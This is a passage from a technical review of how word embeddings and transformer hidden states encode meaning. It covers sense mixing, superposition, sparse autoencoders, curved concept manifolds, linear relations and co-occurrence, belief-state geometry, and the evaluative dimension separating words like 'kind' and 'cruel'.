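Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied words such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They argue that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the two vectors we would get if we relabeled each occurrence by hand as "tie1" (clothing) or "tie2" (match) and trained a vector for each.

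The argument uses a variant of the random walk through topics, in which a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. On Wikipedia, a transformation fitted on two thirds of the words produced vectors for the rest that had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with their GloVe vectors, compared with 0.58 for the untransformed averages.

If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing, then 70% of the surrounding text in its average comes from clothing contexts. A linear transformation keeps these proportions, so

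v(tie) ≈ 0.7 v(tie1) + 0.3 v(tie2).

An earlier version of the paper derived different weights, which involve a logarithm, for vectors fitted to PMI. Suppose "silk" appears near the clothing sense of "tie" 20 times as often as chance predicts and never near the other sense. It then appears near "tie" as a whole 0.7 × 20 = 14 times as often as chance predicts, so its PMI with "tie" is log 14 = 2.64, compared with log 20 = 3.00 for the clothing sense alone. If "goalless" has the same relation to the match sense, its ratio with "tie" is 6 and its PMI is 1.79. The two senses therefore keep 88% and 60% of their PMI, instead of 70% and 30%.

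The logarithm gives the rarer sense more weight than its share of the word's uses, but this effect is limited. If a sense accounts for 1% of a word's uses, a neighbour must appear near that sense more than 100 times as often as chance predicts for its PMI with the whole word to be positive.

To test the weighted sum, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. With 1,000 merged pairs, the average cosine between the new vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91 for GloVe but only 0.72 for their own embedding method. These results support a sum of some kind, but they provide little evidence about the weights. For example, if the two sense vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the sums with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.88, 0.60) have a cosine of 0.98 with each other.

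The same mixing affects words for values. "Kind" can mean "gentle" or "type", so the difference between the vectors for "kind" and "cruel" partly reflects the "type" meaning.

### Recovering the senses

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum does not tell us what the parts are, because any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by requiring different words to share their parts. They used a method called sparse coding to look for about 2,000 vectors, called discourse atoms, such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. The word vectors had 300 dimensions, so there were almost seven times as many atoms as dimensions.

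For "bank", the method chose five atoms. The words nearest to each were:

- "hsbc", "citibank" and "banking"
- "believe", "own" and "actual"
- "river", "tributaries" and "watershed"
- "masjid", "chowk" and "bazar"
- "hermetic", "occult" and "freemasonry".

The first and third are the senses a dictionary would list. The last is a mistake, which the researchers say is common for the last atom or two. The method did about as well as non-native English speakers on a test of picking out a word's real senses from a list that included senses of other words.

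About 10% of the atoms had no clear meaning. When the researchers repeated the procedure from different random starting points, about two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others. The remaining third depended on the starting point, so finding an atom in a single run is weak evidence that the embedding contains a corresponding concept.

### More concepts than dimensions

Interpretability researchers call the storage of more concepts than dimensions superposition. In the standard account, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. A feature here is any property that can be present or absent, such as "mentions a dog". The reconstruction ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

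With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

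*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses an example of two features in one dimension to show why features can share dimensions more easily when they are rarely present. The first feature adds 1 to a number h, and the second subtracts 1. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). These readings are wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, both are present in 0.25% of cases, and the readings account for 95% of each feature's variance.

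A linear formula without the ReLU explains only half of the variance, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a concept can be present even when a linear probe scores low. This matters less for yes-or-no probes, because checking whether h is above 0.5 detects the first feature as reliably as the ReLU does.

In a large model, any two feature directions overlap only slightly, but many features can be active together. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative. Suppose we measure a feature by taking the dot product of the model's activation with that feature's direction. If 64 other features with random directions are active at strength 1, the measurement for an absent feature is typically off by √64/64 = 0.125. With 1,024 active features, the error is typically 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from a weakly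 active feature.

### When overlap carries meaning

In this account, overlap is harmful interference that the network keeps small or filters out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can instead help when concepts tend to occur together.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together, and a network stored both in one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. When both are present, the stored number is 1.41, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives the correct value of 1 for each word. Half of that value comes from the other word. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas they would add up to 2 if the words were stored in separate dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, so favours the shared dimension.

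In this extreme case, the network can't tell the two words apart. Elhage and colleagues had observed that when a network has too few dimensions, it may represent such a pair only by their sum. But real words have many partial correlations, and they can share dimensions and still be distinguishable. To study this, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on Wikipedia passages. They converted each passage into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which common words it contained, and the network had to compress and reconstruct the list.

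In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in the principal components of the passages. No two of these directions were perpendicular, but a linear formula still recovered which months were present in a passage, explaining 98% of the variance. The direction for "Christmas" pointed toward the winter months, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

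The network used both sharing and filtering to reconstruct words related to the Beatles. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU helped suppress the false signal. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear formula could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

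These results connect superposition to the spectral theory. Without a ReLU, the best network of this type keeps the strongest principal components of the data, much as a word2vec-like model keeps the top eigenmodes of M*. Prieto and colleagues therefore describe principal component analysis as a form of superposition. With the ReLU, networks stay close to this solution when they have few dimensions or when training includes weight decay. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged them in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions and in pairs of opposite directions when it had six to ten.

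Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition (2025)* trained ten small models on each of several kinds of data and checked whether they placed the same classes close together. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between models was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when the correlations extended across all of them. An overlap between related concepts is therefore more likely to recur across training runs than an overlap between concepts that never occur together, which may be an accident of one run.

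Meaningful geometry can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, and showed it each pair of cities only once. The network still developed a map. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates lowered its accuracy just from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. This map came from the task, so a map in a language model could come from word statistics, a need to calculate with locations, or both. The experiments used much simpler networks than language models, and Prieto and colleagues have no general rule for when a network will rely on sharing rather than filtering.

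### Curves in a sparse dictionary

Sparse autoencoders apply sparse coding to the hidden states of language models. For a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(xW) and x ≈ zD.

The rows of D are the learned dictionary vectors, and z contains the amount of each one. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at zero. Arora and colleagues searched for the best few dictionary vectors for each word, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes the amounts in a single step.

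This format does not suit curves very well. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary contains four vectors pointing in the four compass directions. A month 30 degrees from one of them is 0.87 of that vector plus 0.5 of the next, so it takes two active entries with a total of 1.37. If the month has its own vector, it takes one entry of 1. A dictionary with enough room can therefore make its descriptions sparser by splitting the circle into twelve separate month detectors, but a list of those detectors doesn't show that the months form a circle.

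In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 dictionary vectors for the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The concepts they tested included days of the week, years, colours, ages and temperatures, but not months.

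The autoencoders preserved the curves but split each one among many dictionary vectors, which each covered part of the curve with a good deal of overlap. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. Ideally, a few vectors would span the space that contains a curve, and all of them would help describe every point on it. On the curve for days, individual vectors responded mainly to particular days. On the curve for years, some vectors responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

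This failure can be avoided. On artificial data with known curves, the autoencoders came closest to the ideal when about the right number of vectors were active, and did worse with fewer or more. In a real model, however, nobody knows the right number in advance, and it may differ between concepts.

Grouping the pieces is possible but unreliable. Two vectors that cover different parts of a curve may point in different directions, so comparing their directions doesn't show that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues got better results by grouping vectors according to how often they were active together, using a statistical model that separates direct links from indirect ones. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, the comparison in which it did better used only three concepts with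 three vectors each.

They also found that different autoencoders learned different dictionary vectors but agreed closely on the shape of each curve. This suggests that the shape is a property of the language model, while the individual vectors depend partly on the autoencoder. The curvature may also explain why steering with a single dictionary vector often works badly, since moving a hidden state in a straight line soon takes it off the curve. When the researchers instead moved hidden states from the average for one day toward the average for the next, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. But experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that the states in between do not represent times between the two days.

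One response is to change the dictionary so that its vectors are used in groups. *Structuring Sparsity (2026)* uses such dictionaries to capture curved visual concepts.

### Eigenmodes and dictionary vectors

Eigenmodes and sparse dictionaries are two ways to describe the same space. Eigenmodes are perpendicular and ordered by strength, and a word can have a coordinate on every one. A sparse dictionary can contain many more vectors than the space has dimensions, in no particular order, but each representation is described with only a few of them.

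An eigenmode captures as much variation as possible, so it can blend concepts that people name separately. Suppose that out of 100,000 passages, 1,000 describe something harmful, 1,000 describe something illegal, and 600 of these describe something that is both. The correlation between the two concepts is about 0.6. If a model gives them perpendicular directions of equal length, the first principal component of the passages is the sum of the two directions. It has 1.6 times the variance of a single concept and measures harm and illegality together. The second is their difference, which has 0.4 times the variance and separates what is harmful but legal from what is illegal but harmless. Neither component represents harm alone, and a model with room for only one of them would keep the first.

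A sparse description can separate the concepts. The table shows how many entries each kind of passage needs:

| Passages | Number | Harmful, illegal | Sum, difference | Only harmful, only illegal, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 400 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Illegal only | 400 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 600 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total entries | | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,400 |

With two vectors, the named concepts give a sparser description than the principal components, because passages with only one of the properties outnumber those with both. A dictionary with a third vector can give an even sparser description by assigning that vector to the combination. A researcher who then monitored only the vector that seemed to mean "harmful" would miss 600 of the 1,000 harmful passages. Shi and colleagues list the splitting of one feature into several among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. They also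 describe a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose vectors had barely moved from their random starting positions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's vectors match the model's own concepts.

Eigenmodes are better than a dictionary for finding gradual or widely shared concepts, such as the time of year or the broad split between plants and animals. For simple embeddings, theory can also use word counts to predict the eigenmodes and the order in which the model learns them. Eigenmodes work poorly for finding rare concepts, partly because the weaker modes are noisy. A dictionary is more useful for finding which of thousands of specific topics a text involves.

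Elhage and colleagues found a similar division in their toy models. Principal components worked better as features became more correlated, and superposition worked better as features became rarer. The models used a mixture of the two strategies for features that were both correlated and rare. Cruelty is probably both rare in text and correlated with concepts such as violence.

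## What carries over to trained transformers and what does not

The theory of word embeddings should transfer best to the fixed vectors that a transformer has for each token, one set at its input and one at its output. The theory mostly holds for these vectors, but some of its predictions fail even for them.

### Input embeddings

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the input vectors of two open models through training, using 153 saved versions (checkpoints) of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they correlated the distances between word vectors with human ratings of word similarity.

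For Pythia, the correlation with one standard set of ratings came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Grammatical groupings, such as parts of speech, peaked at around 15% of training and then weakened slightly. (In OLMo, the part-of-speech grouping kept improving.) The vectors kept moving long after that, and the largest late changes brought rare technical nouns closer to their own plurals. This loosely fits the spectral theory, in which strong patterns are learned before weak ones.

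Other findings fit less well. PMI and M* divide out how common each word is, so word frequency should have little effect on the geometry. But in Pythia, words of similar frequency rank moved steadily closer together throughout training.

The solvable model also starts from vectors so short that their random directions have almost no effect on the final geometry. Papadimitriou and Prince examined the 1,000 most common words and found that only the top 100 had lost all resemblance to their random starting arrangement. Most of the others kept some resemblance, and less frequent words kept more. "Cruel" is rarer than any of these words, so part of its distance from "kind" may come from the random start. Comparing models trained from different starts would reveal such effects.

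The input vectors also encode a narrower kind of similarity than GloVe's. Distances between Pythia's input vectors correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Pythia's correlation with relatedness may be lower because a transformer can pick up related words from the context, which makes it less useful to store relatedness in the input vectors.

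The input and output vectors have different geometries. In Karkada and colleagues' theoretical solution for separate word and context vectors, any two words are the same distance apart in both sets. In Pythia, the distances between input vectors correlated only weakly with the distances between output vectors. The correlation peaked about 15% of the way through training and was stronger for common words. A direction found in one set may therefore be missing from the other, even though both sets match human similarity ratings about equally well.

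### Unembedding vectors

The evidence for the theory is stronger at the output, because Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors follow the predicted order of broad and narrow splits. *Learning to Read Out* shows when this kind of structure appears. The study fitted a single sparse dictionary to the unembedding vectors from all checkpoints, which makes it possible to trace one entry through training.

In three Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the unembedding vectors reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In the smallest model, probes started at chance and could pick out all 35 of the tested WordNet categories by step 1,000. These categories are all broad, so this result does not show whether broad distinctions come before narrow ones. OLMo-2-7B changed most at 1% to 3% of the way through training, but its peak was not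 clearly stronger than chance.

During this period, the hidden states can encode a distinction before the unembedding vectors align with it. For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are" rather than "is". By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, but the model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. Substituting the unembedding vectors from any other intermediate checkpoint did not help. The hidden states separated singular from plural along a direction that did not yet match the difference between the two verbs' unembedding vectors.

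Theories of next-token training describe the hidden states and unembedding vectors once they fit together, but leave out the earlier stage, before they do. That stage matters for monitoring a model during training, because a probe may find a concept before it shows in the model's outputs.

The timing also depends on the learning rate, not only on the text. The researchers trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding vectors, meaning the size of their training steps. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical dictionary entry peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, with little effect on the models' final performance. In the solvable model, by contrast, the order and relative timing of the modes depend on their eigenvalues and starting strength. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the unembedding vectors made up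 about 42% of these small models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

### How often two terms have to meet

Between the input and the output, a model has to connect "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" or "France" to "Paris". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when such connections become linear. For each of 25 factual relations, they looked for a table W and a vector b such that

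o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the hidden state for the subject in a middle layer and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. A parallel difference is the special case in which the formula only adds a fixed vector. They estimated W from eight examples per relation, by calculating how small changes to s affect o.

They tested the formula by using it to calculate edits to one subject's hidden state that should make the model give another subject's answer, for example by saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work. They also counted how often each subject-object pair appeared in the same training sequence, and compared each relation's average count with its causality score.

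| Model | Training corpus | Average meetings per pair for scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | The Pile | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | about 4,000 |

The counts for GPT-J cover whole documents, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Across relations and checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object. The stage of training made little difference. Even after 41 billion of OLMo's roughly two trillion training tokens, a relation that had passed the threshold was very likely to have a high score.

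Such thresholds would make sense under the spectral theory, since a pattern has to be stronger than the noise in the counts before it stands out. But the theory does not predict the threshold values or explain why the smaller OLMo model needs four times as many co-occurrences.

Chiang and colleagues found that word2vec kept most of its accuracy on analogies even when the related words never appeared together, so co-occurrence itself may not be what makes the relation linear. How often "France" and "Paris" appear together may mainly reflect how much text there is about countries and their capitals. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since testing one would mean retraining the models on altered text.

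They also tried the inference in reverse, and the results point to the same conclusion. They fitted a formula that predicts how often terms appeared in OLMo's training data from how linear the relations are, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of the object's frequency were within a factor of ten of the true value in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a formula based on the model's confidence in its answers. They report that its predictions of how often the subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

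Linearity is not necessary for a correct answer either. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation with co-occurrence fell to 0.42. The researchers suspect that co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text expresses such relations. A text can describe what historians do without pairing the word "historian" with any particular phrase. The same is likely true of cruelty, which stories often depict without using the word.

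### What context adds

Once a network can select information from its context, pair counts predict less of what it does. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied this using transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what is happening around the speakers. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The model therefore had to learn the connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

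The test used 100 common nouns in sentence patterns that never appeared in training. In one example, a note said that a child had asked for a new book, and the speech that followed began "I love this". The researchers measured how much more probable the spoken "book" became when the note mentioned a book instead of another object, such as a toy. They call this difference in log probability the grounding information gain.

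At each checkpoint, they also calculated how much of the variation in this gain between words could be explained by how often each word's two forms had appeared together in training. In the transformers, this share rose sharply at first and then fell while the gain kept growing. Mamba-2, a newer design without attention, showed the same pattern. In an LSTM, an older design that compresses the whole context into a fixed-size summary, the share kept rising but the gain stayed small. The share also rose and then fell in transformers trained on dialogues about images, where the image took the place of the notes.

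The fall is weaker evidence against pair statistics than it looks. A model may learn the connection for common words first and for rare words later, which would weaken the link with co-occurrence counts even in word2vec. The comparison also used raw counts instead of PMI.

The experiments on the mechanism are more convincing. In a 12-layer transformer, certain attention heads (components that move information between positions), mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from the "book" in the note to the position just before the spoken "book". Switching them off after 20,000 training steps raised the average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. Word2vec has no counterpart to these heads because it can't choose which surrounding words to use.

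Context also changes the geometry. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months on their own and found that the ambiguous "May" was off the circle in every layer, as it is among fixed word vectors. When they put each name after "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the arrangement of the months became more circular.

So the theory describes the vector that the model starts from but not how the layers correct it, a gap that Karkada and colleagues acknowledge. In this example, the correction makes the hidden states fit the theory better than fixed vectors do, because the derivation of the circle assumes each month's name has only one meaning. "Kind", like "May", has more than one meaning, so a researcher collecting its hidden states should use sentences that make clear which meaning applies, and avoid the first few layers.

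### Geometry that pair counts cannot produce

Transformers can also learn geometry with no basis in pair statistics, a possibility that the examples of the months and "May" leave open. Shai, Marzen and colleagues showed this with artificial text in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), using models trained on sequences from processes with a few hidden states. To predict such a sequence, an observer has to work out which state the process is probably in.

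Suppose a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 has seen either the fixed 1 or a random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because a random digit is 1 only half the time. The observer should therefore give a probability of 2/3 to a random digit coming next, 1/3 to the fixed 0 and zero to the fixed 1. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. They mark a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and the point moves with each new digit.

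For a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on its output and fitted a linear formula from the 64-dimensional final hidden states to the correct beliefs. The formula's outputs reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the formula, its outputs all fell at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

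A second process rules out pair counts as the source. It produces two random binary digits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two are the same and 1 if they differ. The four possible triples, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely. Any two digits in a triple are independent, so every pair co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts. The PMI table and M* therefore contain only zeros, and word2vec would have nothing to learn.

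An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, and the transformer represented all of them. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than those between the correct next-digit probabilities (R² = 0.31), because different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next digit but different ones for later digits.

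Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the hidden states from all layers, and the final layer alone did not contain it. This agrees with the theory of next-token training, which concerns the final hidden states and gives no reason for them to separate two contexts with the same next-token probabilities. The earlier layers carry information that the theory does not cover.

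These models were tiny, with two or three possible tokens and three to five hidden states. The beliefs needed for natural text would take far more dimensions than a language model's hidden state has, so the model could represent them only in compressed form. Pair counts could still matter in natural text, where they are far from zero. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, and they suggest that richer representations build on these early word statistics.

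### Whether models compute with the geometry

The strongest evidence that transformers use parallel differences comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). They converted the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium into word predictions after every layer. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the top prediction in layer 18 was "Poland". In layer 19, the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, added a vector to the hidden state, and the top prediction became "Warsaw".

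They then inserted the same vector into a run on a meaningless prompt that repeated "table mug free China", at a point where the hidden state represented "China". Nothing in the prompt called for a capital, but the vector changed the model's prediction to "Beijing".

Across the countries tested, this intervention made the correct capital the top prediction 21.3% of the time. A vector for capitalizing words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%. Correct answers that did not reach the top usually moved up, and the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third. But the capital-city vector had no real effect in 37% of cases, and in the larger GPT-J only the capitalization vector worked well.

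The mechanism appears to work only for relations in which each item has exactly one partner. Word embeddings have a similar weakness, since they gave poor results for going from a US state to one of its cities. The mechanism also seems to serve only for recalling facts from training, because disabling many of the feed-forward networks did little harm when the prompt contained the answer. So adding a fixed difference vector is one of several ways a transformer can answer a question, and a successful analogy does not show which one it used.

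Hidden states also contain much that has nothing to do with meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", whose representation may also record that the word starts with "b" and looks like "coat". The paper argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works in language models only within the part of the space that carries meaning. For spelling tasks, such as finding a word's first letter, arithmetic in a different part of the space was much more accurate than arithmetic on whole hidden states. Averaging many differences between good and bad words could also pick up spelling or grammar if the two lists differ in those ways.

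Models can also use curves in calculations. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than visible text, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how many fit on a line, and how long the next word is.

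The average hidden states for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Ten entries of a sparse dictionary together cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts. A linear probe could predict the count very accurately (R² = 0.985), even though the count does not lie along a single direction.

The model uses the curve to determine whether the next word fits on the line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that their dot product is largest when the count is a certain amount below the width. A head tuned to a gap of eight, for instance, would respond most at character 42 of a 50-character line. Together, heads tuned to different gaps estimate the remaining space. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word in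 nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

By changing the curve, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that it affects the model's predictions. Deleting its dimensions greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but barely affected other predictions. In a line of 42 characters, they also replaced the part of the hidden state within the six dimensions with its average for other character counts, which changed whether the model started a new line. This evidence is more complete than the evidence for the circle of days because it also covers how the model calculates with the curve.

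The curve for character counts has the same kind of ripples as the one for historical years. Unlike that curve, it cannot come from word co-occurrence, because no word stands for being 42 characters into a line. Many attention heads build up the count from the lengths of the tokens. The mathematics of waves may still apply, because it requires only that the similarity between two representations depend on the distance between their values. That similarity can come from word co-occurrence or from a calculation, so we cannot tell which one produced a rippled curve just by finding the curve in a model.

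### Which results transfer

The table compares the main theoretical results with the evidence from transformers. "Proved" means proved under each theorem's assumptions, which real text and training meet only approximately.

| Result | Word embeddings | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Training factorizes a table of associations | Proved for skip-gram with enough dimensions, and for the solvable model with any number | Proved only for simplified models in which every context has its own free vector |
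| Strong, broad patterns come first | Proved for the solvable model with a very small start | Observed in small models and loosely in large ones; the timing also depends on learning rates |
| The random start leaves no trace | Follows from a very small start | Contradicted in the input vectors of Pythia and OLMo, except for the most common words |
| Both sets of word vectors have the same geometry | Proved for a special starting point | Contradicted in Pythia, where input and output distances correlate only weakly |
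| Differences in one attribute are parallel | Proved for independent attributes | Observed for some one-to-one relations; linear maps, a looser form, are reliable mainly for frequent pairs |
| Months form a circle and years an open curve | Proved for associations that depend only on distance in time | Observed in Gemma 2 2B, with "May" in place only when the context identifies it as a month |
| A linear probe can recover dates and places | Proved for evenly spaced positions that wrap around | Observed in Llama-2 |
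| Categories split from broad to narrow | Proved for complete, regular trees | Observed in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, and more weakly in middle layers |
| An ambiguous word's vector mixes its senses | Derived from a model of how text is generated | Observed for "May" on its own; contradicted once context settles the meaning |
| The geometry survives without direct meetings between the words | Proved for large vocabularies that share an attribute | Open, because a test requires retraining on altered text |
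| Pair counts determine the geometry | True by design, apart from the effects of the random start | Contradicted by belief states and character counts |

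## What word statistics encode about values

Karkada and colleagues developed their theory to explain months and maps, and Korchinski and colleagues developed theirs to explain analogies. Neither group discusses values, so predictions about words such as "good" and "cruel" are inferences from the mathematics.

### What the theory predicts

In Korchinski and colleagues' attribute model, an attribute's eigenvalue grows with the number of words. Suppose that evaluation is +1 for words like "kind", −1 for words like "cruel" and 0 for neutral words like "table". It adds a small amount c to the PMI of two words with the same sign and subtracts c if their signs differ. The pattern of +1s, −1s and 0s is then an eigenvector of this part of the table, with eigenvalue

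c × (number of evaluative words).

If the coefficient c is 0.1 and 3,000 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 are evaluative, the eigenvalue for evaluation is 300. Royalty might have a much larger coefficient of 0.69, but if only 100 words are related to royalty, its eigenvalue is 69. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every cell, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 200, so only the eigenvalue for evaluation exceeds the noise.

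The effect on context also has to be consistent. If evaluation raised the PMI of matching words in three quarters of cases and lowered it in the rest, the average coefficient would fall to 0.05 and the eigenvalue to 150, which is below the noise. A broad contrast between good and bad should therefore be easier to find than a concept that few words express or that affects its contexts differently from topic to topic.

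Good and bad words can be close together even when the evaluative direction is strong. Each evaluative word has a coordinate of ±√0.1 = ±0.32 on this axis, so "kind" and "cruel" are only 0.63 apart along it. If both vectors have length one and the words share all their other attributes, such as describing how people behave, their cosine is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. "Benevolent" has the same evaluation as "kind", but if the two have opposite values for formality and other attributes that make up 0.15 of the squared length, their cosine is only 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which makes "kind" closer to its opposite than to a near-synonym.

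Pair counts also don't record who is speaking or why. "Stealing is wrong" and "Nobody here thinks stealing is wrong" both add to the count for "stealing" and "wrong". A word's position is therefore likely to reflect what people say about a thing, including denials, jokes and reports of what others say.

### The antonym problem

Mohammad and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, studied how opposites are used in text. They took 1,358 pairs of opposites from WordNet and made two comparison sets by replacing one word in each pair, either with a synonym of the other word or with an unrelated word of similar frequency. They compared the three sets in the British National Corpus, counting words as co-occurring if they appeared within a five-word window.

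| Word pairs | Average PMI | Average similarity of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 1.47 | 0.064 |
| Synonyms | 0.41 | 0.056 |
| Unrelated words | 0.03 | 0.036 |

Opposites appear in similar contexts, slightly more so than synonyms. The gap of 0.008 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.071 among opposites, so context similarity cannot distinguish opposites from synonyms.

The PMI column contradicts the attribute model, which predicts that two words co-occur less when they differ in an attribute. Writers often put opposites side by side to contrast them, as in "from hot to cold" or "either right or wrong". This probably has little effect on the geometry, since deleting such cells barely changed analogies or the circle of months.

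The rest of each word's row does contain the difference. Mohammad and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Charles and Miller, who removed an adjective from a sentence and asked people to identify it. Most people did not confuse the missing word with its opposite, so the surrounding words must give clues. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that a trained network can extract the distinction between synonyms and antonyms from ordinary word embeddings.

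The problem therefore comes mainly from using overall similarity, which counts all the attributes that two opposites share. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports several studies in which text embeddings from transformers also placed opposites close together, even after training designed to separate texts with different meanings. Separating "kind" from "cruel" requires finding the direction in which they differ.

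### Osgood's dimensions

Psychologists found such a direction in people's judgments long before word embeddings existed. In 1957 Charles Osgood and colleagues published a study in which people rated words on seven-step scales between opposites, such as sweet and sour. Three factors accounted for most of the variation:

- evaluation, which correlated with good–bad, kind–cruel and honest–dishonest, but also with beautiful–ugly
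- potency, which correlated with strong–weak and large–small
- activity, which correlated with active–passive and fast–slow.

Evaluation was the largest. In *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003), Turney and Littman tested whether it can be recovered from pair counts alone. They chose seven positive words, such as "good", "nice" and "fortunate", and seven negative ones, such as "bad", "nasty" and "unfortunate". A word's score is the sum of its PMI with the positive words minus the sum of its PMI with the negative words. They estimated PMI by counting pages where two words appeared within ten words of each other, using the AltaVista search engine, which covered about 350 million English web pages.

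The sign of the score matched human labels for 82.8% of 3,596 words. Accuracy rose above 95% when the method left the mildest words unclassified.

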